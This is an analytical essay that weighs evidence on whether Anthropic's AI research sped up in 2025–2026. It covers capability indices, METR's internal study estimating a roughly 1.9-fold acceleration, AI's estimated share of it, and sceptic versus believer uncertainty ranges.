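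Anthropic also fitted one line to its earlier models' scores and another to its later models' scores, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, reports a ratio of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which model marks the break. The range is wide because the later line was short and depended heavily on Mythos Preview, whose score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Ho and colleagues had found that their method for detecting accelerations often produced false positives, so a bend that depends heavily on one model is weak evidence of an acceleration.

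In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. He noted that Mythos Preview showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but was on trend on the public index, with an estimated ECI of about 161. That is 14 points above OpenAI's o3, which came out a year earlier. Todd's best guess was that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's contains more programming and agentic tasks.

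A reader of Todd's essay pointed out a problem with this explanation. Epoch AI had not yet scored Mythos Preview, so the figure of 161 was a conversion of Anthropic's own score. The two indices could not have disagreed about the model, because there was only one measurement. The difference came from comparing Mythos Preview with two lines. It was on the line for the whole industry and about 6 points above the line for Anthropic. If a point means roughly the same on both scales, Anthropic had been about 6 points behind the industry and had caught up.

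Todd considered catching up himself, along with chance, as one explanation of the jump. He gave three more:

- Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months.
- The model may have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, in which case progress on long tasks should keep accelerating.
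- AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was now progressing three times as fast.

He thought chance, catching up and extra compute were the most plausible explanations. He also predicted that if the jump was real, METR would find an 80% time horizon of around 6 hours. METR's figure in May was 3.1 hours, about half that. It was still about twice the previous best of 1.5 hours, or four months of growth at the usual rate, so it supports a smaller jump than Anthropic's index did.

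Todd's favourite indicator was revenue, because it is hard to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But growth in total revenue can speed up even if no single company's growth does. If OpenAI's revenue always grew 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, their total would grow 4.8-fold a year when Anthropic had a fifth of it and 6.8-fold when Anthropic had half. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic's growth would slow once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI. The rental price of AI chips had also risen by 30% in four months after years of falling, but he could not tell whether the rise was temporary.

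### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's study gave a more direct answer for one company, Anthropic, where METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to excerpts that thezvi quotes, they saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code counts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

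In METR's main measurement, the AECI of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The older rate was 13.6 points a year, so the new rate would be about 26, or 12 points a year more. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary published on uncutnews.ch, says a large acceleration would be surprising because research usually gets harder over time and depends heavily on compute. The internal evidence persuaded most of the METR staff on the project, but some disagreement remained.

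The summary also lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction:

| Could make the estimate too low | Could make it too high |
|---|---|
| Some growth rates had recently risen further | Causes other than AI helped Anthropic's research |
| More automation of research would speed it up again | The AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check |
| The AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects | Growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow |

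The AECI's focus on checkable tasks is a bias only if someone uses the 1.9 figure as evidence about all the work AI might do. Similarly, a slow baseline doesn't make the measured ratio wrong, but it makes the later pace look more remarkable than it is.

Outsiders can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

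This agreement adds little evidence, since McCandlish and METR were looking at the same data. It is also hard to say which answer would have suited Anthropic, because the company was about to sell shares to investors, who may like fast progress, but was also under pressure over safety. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. It also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, so the company did not exaggerate it, at least in that case.

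METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". These thresholds are policy lines, though, so crossing one does not make the estimate of 1.9 more precise.

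### How unreleased models change the trend

Anthropic's estimates had been lower. Thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document published with the model in September) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Infobae reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, excluding the newest unreleased models. These two figures and METR's 1.9 aren't independent, because they use much of the same data.

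The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of the unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Including them raised the estimate by less than 3 AECI points a year. The uncertainty about a single model's score can be larger than that.

The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend than for its average. Thezvi, who believes the acceleration is real, concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single step up at Mythos Preview and no change in the rate before or after it. A step raises the year's average growth rate even if the underlying rate is constant. Adding 5.8 points to a year that would otherwise have brought 13.6 makes the average 1.4 times the underlying rate. A line fitted through models spread evenly over the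 year, with the step in the middle, would show 1.6 times the underlying rate, because such a step raises the slope of the line more than it raises the average. Only models that came after Mythos Preview can show whether fast growth continued, and many of the strongest were unreleased. Thezvi thinks these unreleased models rule out a single step.

We should include unreleased models if we want to measure the pace of research, because otherwise a company that starts holding its models back for longer would seem to slow down. But we have to date all the models in the same way. Suppose a company makes steady progress and always releases models three months after finishing them. If we date the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, 15 months of progress will seem to have taken 12, and we will find a false speed-up of 1.25 times. The risk is greatest for recent models, because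 nobody knows their release dates yet.

Choosing October 2025 as the break could also affect the result. If somebody picks the month where the bend looks sharpest, the ratio will tend to be too high, and an interval calculated for that month alone will be too narrow. A good check is to move the break by a few months either way and report all the ratios, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

### Why it is harder to say what AI caused

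METR had data on the two growth rates it needed to measure the acceleration. To say how much of the acceleration was due to AI, it also needed the growth rate Anthropic would have had without AI, which nobody has observed.

METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR called this figure uncertain. METR was confident, however, that training compute had not started growing faster. This counts against Todd's idea that an unusual increase in compute explained the jump, at least for the year as a whole. But it leaves open other explanations, such as new algorithms, better data, more staff and catching up.

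If Anthropic was about 6 points behind the industry and gained 12 points more than usual, catching up could account for half of the extra gain. A company that is behind can progress faster because its rivals have already shown what works. AI may also have helped Anthropic catch up, in which case the two explanations overlap and their shares needn't add up to 100%.

The 80% applies only to October 2026. METR says causes other than AI probably played a large role when growth sped up in late 2025, so AI's share of the whole year's extra progress was probably lower. News reports have often missed this distinction. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), for example, puts the improvement during "this year" next to the 80%, so a reader could easily apply the 80% to the whole year.

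Roughly 80% of a 0.9-fold increase is 0.72, which would mean that AI made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. We can check this against estimates of how much AI helps researchers. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. Todd also used Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6, and thought it would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used, gives 1.3 for the same speed-up. It would give Todd's 1.2 if the weight of researchers were lowered from 0.55 to 0.39.

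| Researcher uplift | Where the figure comes from | Pace with a weight of 0.55 | Pace with a weight of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, from code counts | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff, March | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 12 | Anthropic's staff, October | 3.9 | 2.6 |

With the higher weight, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's figure. With the lower weight, they would have to be about four times as productive, the figure the staff claimed in March. Todd reports that Anthropic expected a fourfold productivity gain to make progress less than twice as fast, which implies a weight below 0.5. The answer depends on how much limited compute slows researchers, which METR's public evidence isn't enough to determine.

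With either weight, the October polls imply a faster pace than METR measured, so they are too high. This is partly because they describe one moment at the end of the year. According to The Indian Express, the people polled were using Anthropic's most capable internal model, and they reported twice the gain that staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A tool that new affects the next models more than the ones already finished.

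OpenAI provides the closest thing to a second test of whether heavy use of AI speeds up progress. Its researchers also use agents heavily, yet its internal index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as the public one. If heavy use of AI had a similar effect everywhere, we would expect OpenAI to have accelerated nearly as much as Anthropic. This is weak evidence that something specific to Anthropic contributed to its acceleration, because the two companies' indices contain different tests and OpenAI compared its rate with the public index rather than with its own past.

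Staff in METR's interviews said that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the main stages of training on its own. This doesn't rule out a large speed-up, since an assistant can save a lot of time.

### Errors the sources share

The table lists the main evidence and its likely errors.

| Evidence | What it measures | Likely direction of error | Error it shares with others |
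|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's public index | Test scores of released models | Too high for general ability, too low for unreleased models | Favours checkable tasks |
| OpenAI's internal index | Test scores inside OpenAI | Too high for general ability | Favours checkable tasks; company chose to publish it |
| METR's factor of 1.9 | Test scores inside Anthropic | Unclear | Favours checkable tasks; relies on Anthropic's data |
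| METR's figure of 80% | AI's share of the current speed-up | Too high for the whole year | Relies on Anthropic's data and staff |
| Kwa's estimate | Researcher uplift | Probably too high | Relies on Anthropic's data |
| Staff polls | Researchers' own view of their uplift | Far too high | Relies on people judging their own work |
| Combined revenue | What customers pay for AI | Too high for ability while adoption spreads | Few of the above |

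Except for revenue and Epoch AI's public index, everything in the table came from inside an AI company.

### A range for each question

For public models, the two ratios were 0.9 and 1.2. METR's time horizons suggest a slight speedup, because Mythos Preview was a few months ahead of the usual pace. A factor of 1.1 is a reasonable best estimate, with a 90% range of about 0.8 to 1.4 to allow for errors in individual scores.

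For test scores inside Anthropic, we start from METR's estimate of 1.9. Its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to noise of 0.16 in natural logs. The known biases go in both directions and nobody has measured them, so we keep 1.9 as the central estimate and add an uncertainty of 0.2 for bias. The total error is √(0.16² + 0.2²), or 0.26, which gives a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.9, nearly the same as the range METR reached by judgement.

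We combine two estimates of the speed-up that AI caused. METR's figures imply 1.7, with an error of perhaps 0.3, and the estimates of researcher uplift imply about 1.5, with an error of perhaps 0.2. Weighting them by their precision gives 1.6. Both rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's judgement about AI's share may draw on the same uplift figures, so we add a shared error of 0.15. The 90% range is then 1.1 to 2.3. The two estimates also agree slightly less well than they appear to, because uplift includes all the help AI gives, while the acceleration includes only what has changed since the baseline.

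Someone who doubts the acceleration and someone who believes in it would adjust these figures differently:

| Question | Best estimate | 90% range | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models' test scores | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Test scores inside Anthropic | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Speed-up caused by AI at Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

For public models, the sceptic relies on Epoch AI's index since Gemini 3 Pro. The believer cites the 7-point gain from Gemini 3 Pro to Mythos Preview, which took less than five months and implies a rate 1.2 times as high as before.

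For Anthropic, the sceptic treats the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-off and suspects that the newest models' dates are three months too early. The sceptic therefore subtracts 5.8 points for the jump from the year's 26 and divides the rest by 1.25 for the extra three months, which leaves 16 points a year, or 1.2 times the older rate. The believer assumes the pace rose steadily through the year. If it began at the older rate and averaged 1.9 times that rate, it had reached 2.8 times by October.

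The sceptic credits AI with half of a small acceleration, which gives 1.1, while the believer credits it with 80% of a large one, which gives 2.4.

The sceptic and the believer barely disagree about public models. They mostly disagree about one company's unreleased models and what that company would have achieved without AI. Even if the sceptic's figures are right, public models are still improving at the fast rate that began in 2024.

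### What would change the estimates

Public tests of Model 4 could settle part of the dispute. If Mythos Preview, at 161, was on the industry's trend line in April 2026, that line reached about 168 in October. If Anthropic was improving at 1.9 times its older rate, it would have had a model at about 174 by then. A public score near 174 would support METR's measurement, and one near 168 would support the sceptic.

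The score has to be compared with the line on the date Anthropic finished the model. By March 2027 the public line will also have reached about 174. If Anthropic waits until then to release Model 4, the model will look like an ordinary new release, and the public trend will show no acceleration even if METR was right.

Later models will show whether the fast pace lasts. The gap between growth at 26 points a year and growth at 14 widens by 6 points every six months, about twice the typical uncertainty in one score, so two or three more models should be enough to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* describes a possible slowdown, in which time horizons go back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 because companies can't keep raising the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning. METR saw no major obstacle to progress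 over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in that conclusion.

Anthropic promised its own report on the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". To be useful, the report would have to give each model's score and the date its training finished, and show how staff numbers and computing for experiments had changed. In a November TechCrunch headline listed by Marketplace, Anthropic says it is very close to AI that can build itself. That claim is about what AI will soon be able to do, not how much it has sped up research so far.

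The estimate of AI's role would improve most if Anthropic randomly gave some research projects its newest model and others an older one, then compared how long they took to reach the same result. METR has already done this with a single eight-hour task. Whole projects would take longer, but they would include the time spent waiting for experiments, and much of the disagreement about compute is about that wait.

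Evidence from outside the companies would help too, because it wouldn't depend on their choice of tests or data. METR's *Notes* lists an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush that looks for an acceleration in public discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such counts can also mislead, since people may look harder for discoveries once AI makes searching easier. But if discoveries sped up in fields that AI companies don't train for, it would be hard to attribute the acceleration to the tests.
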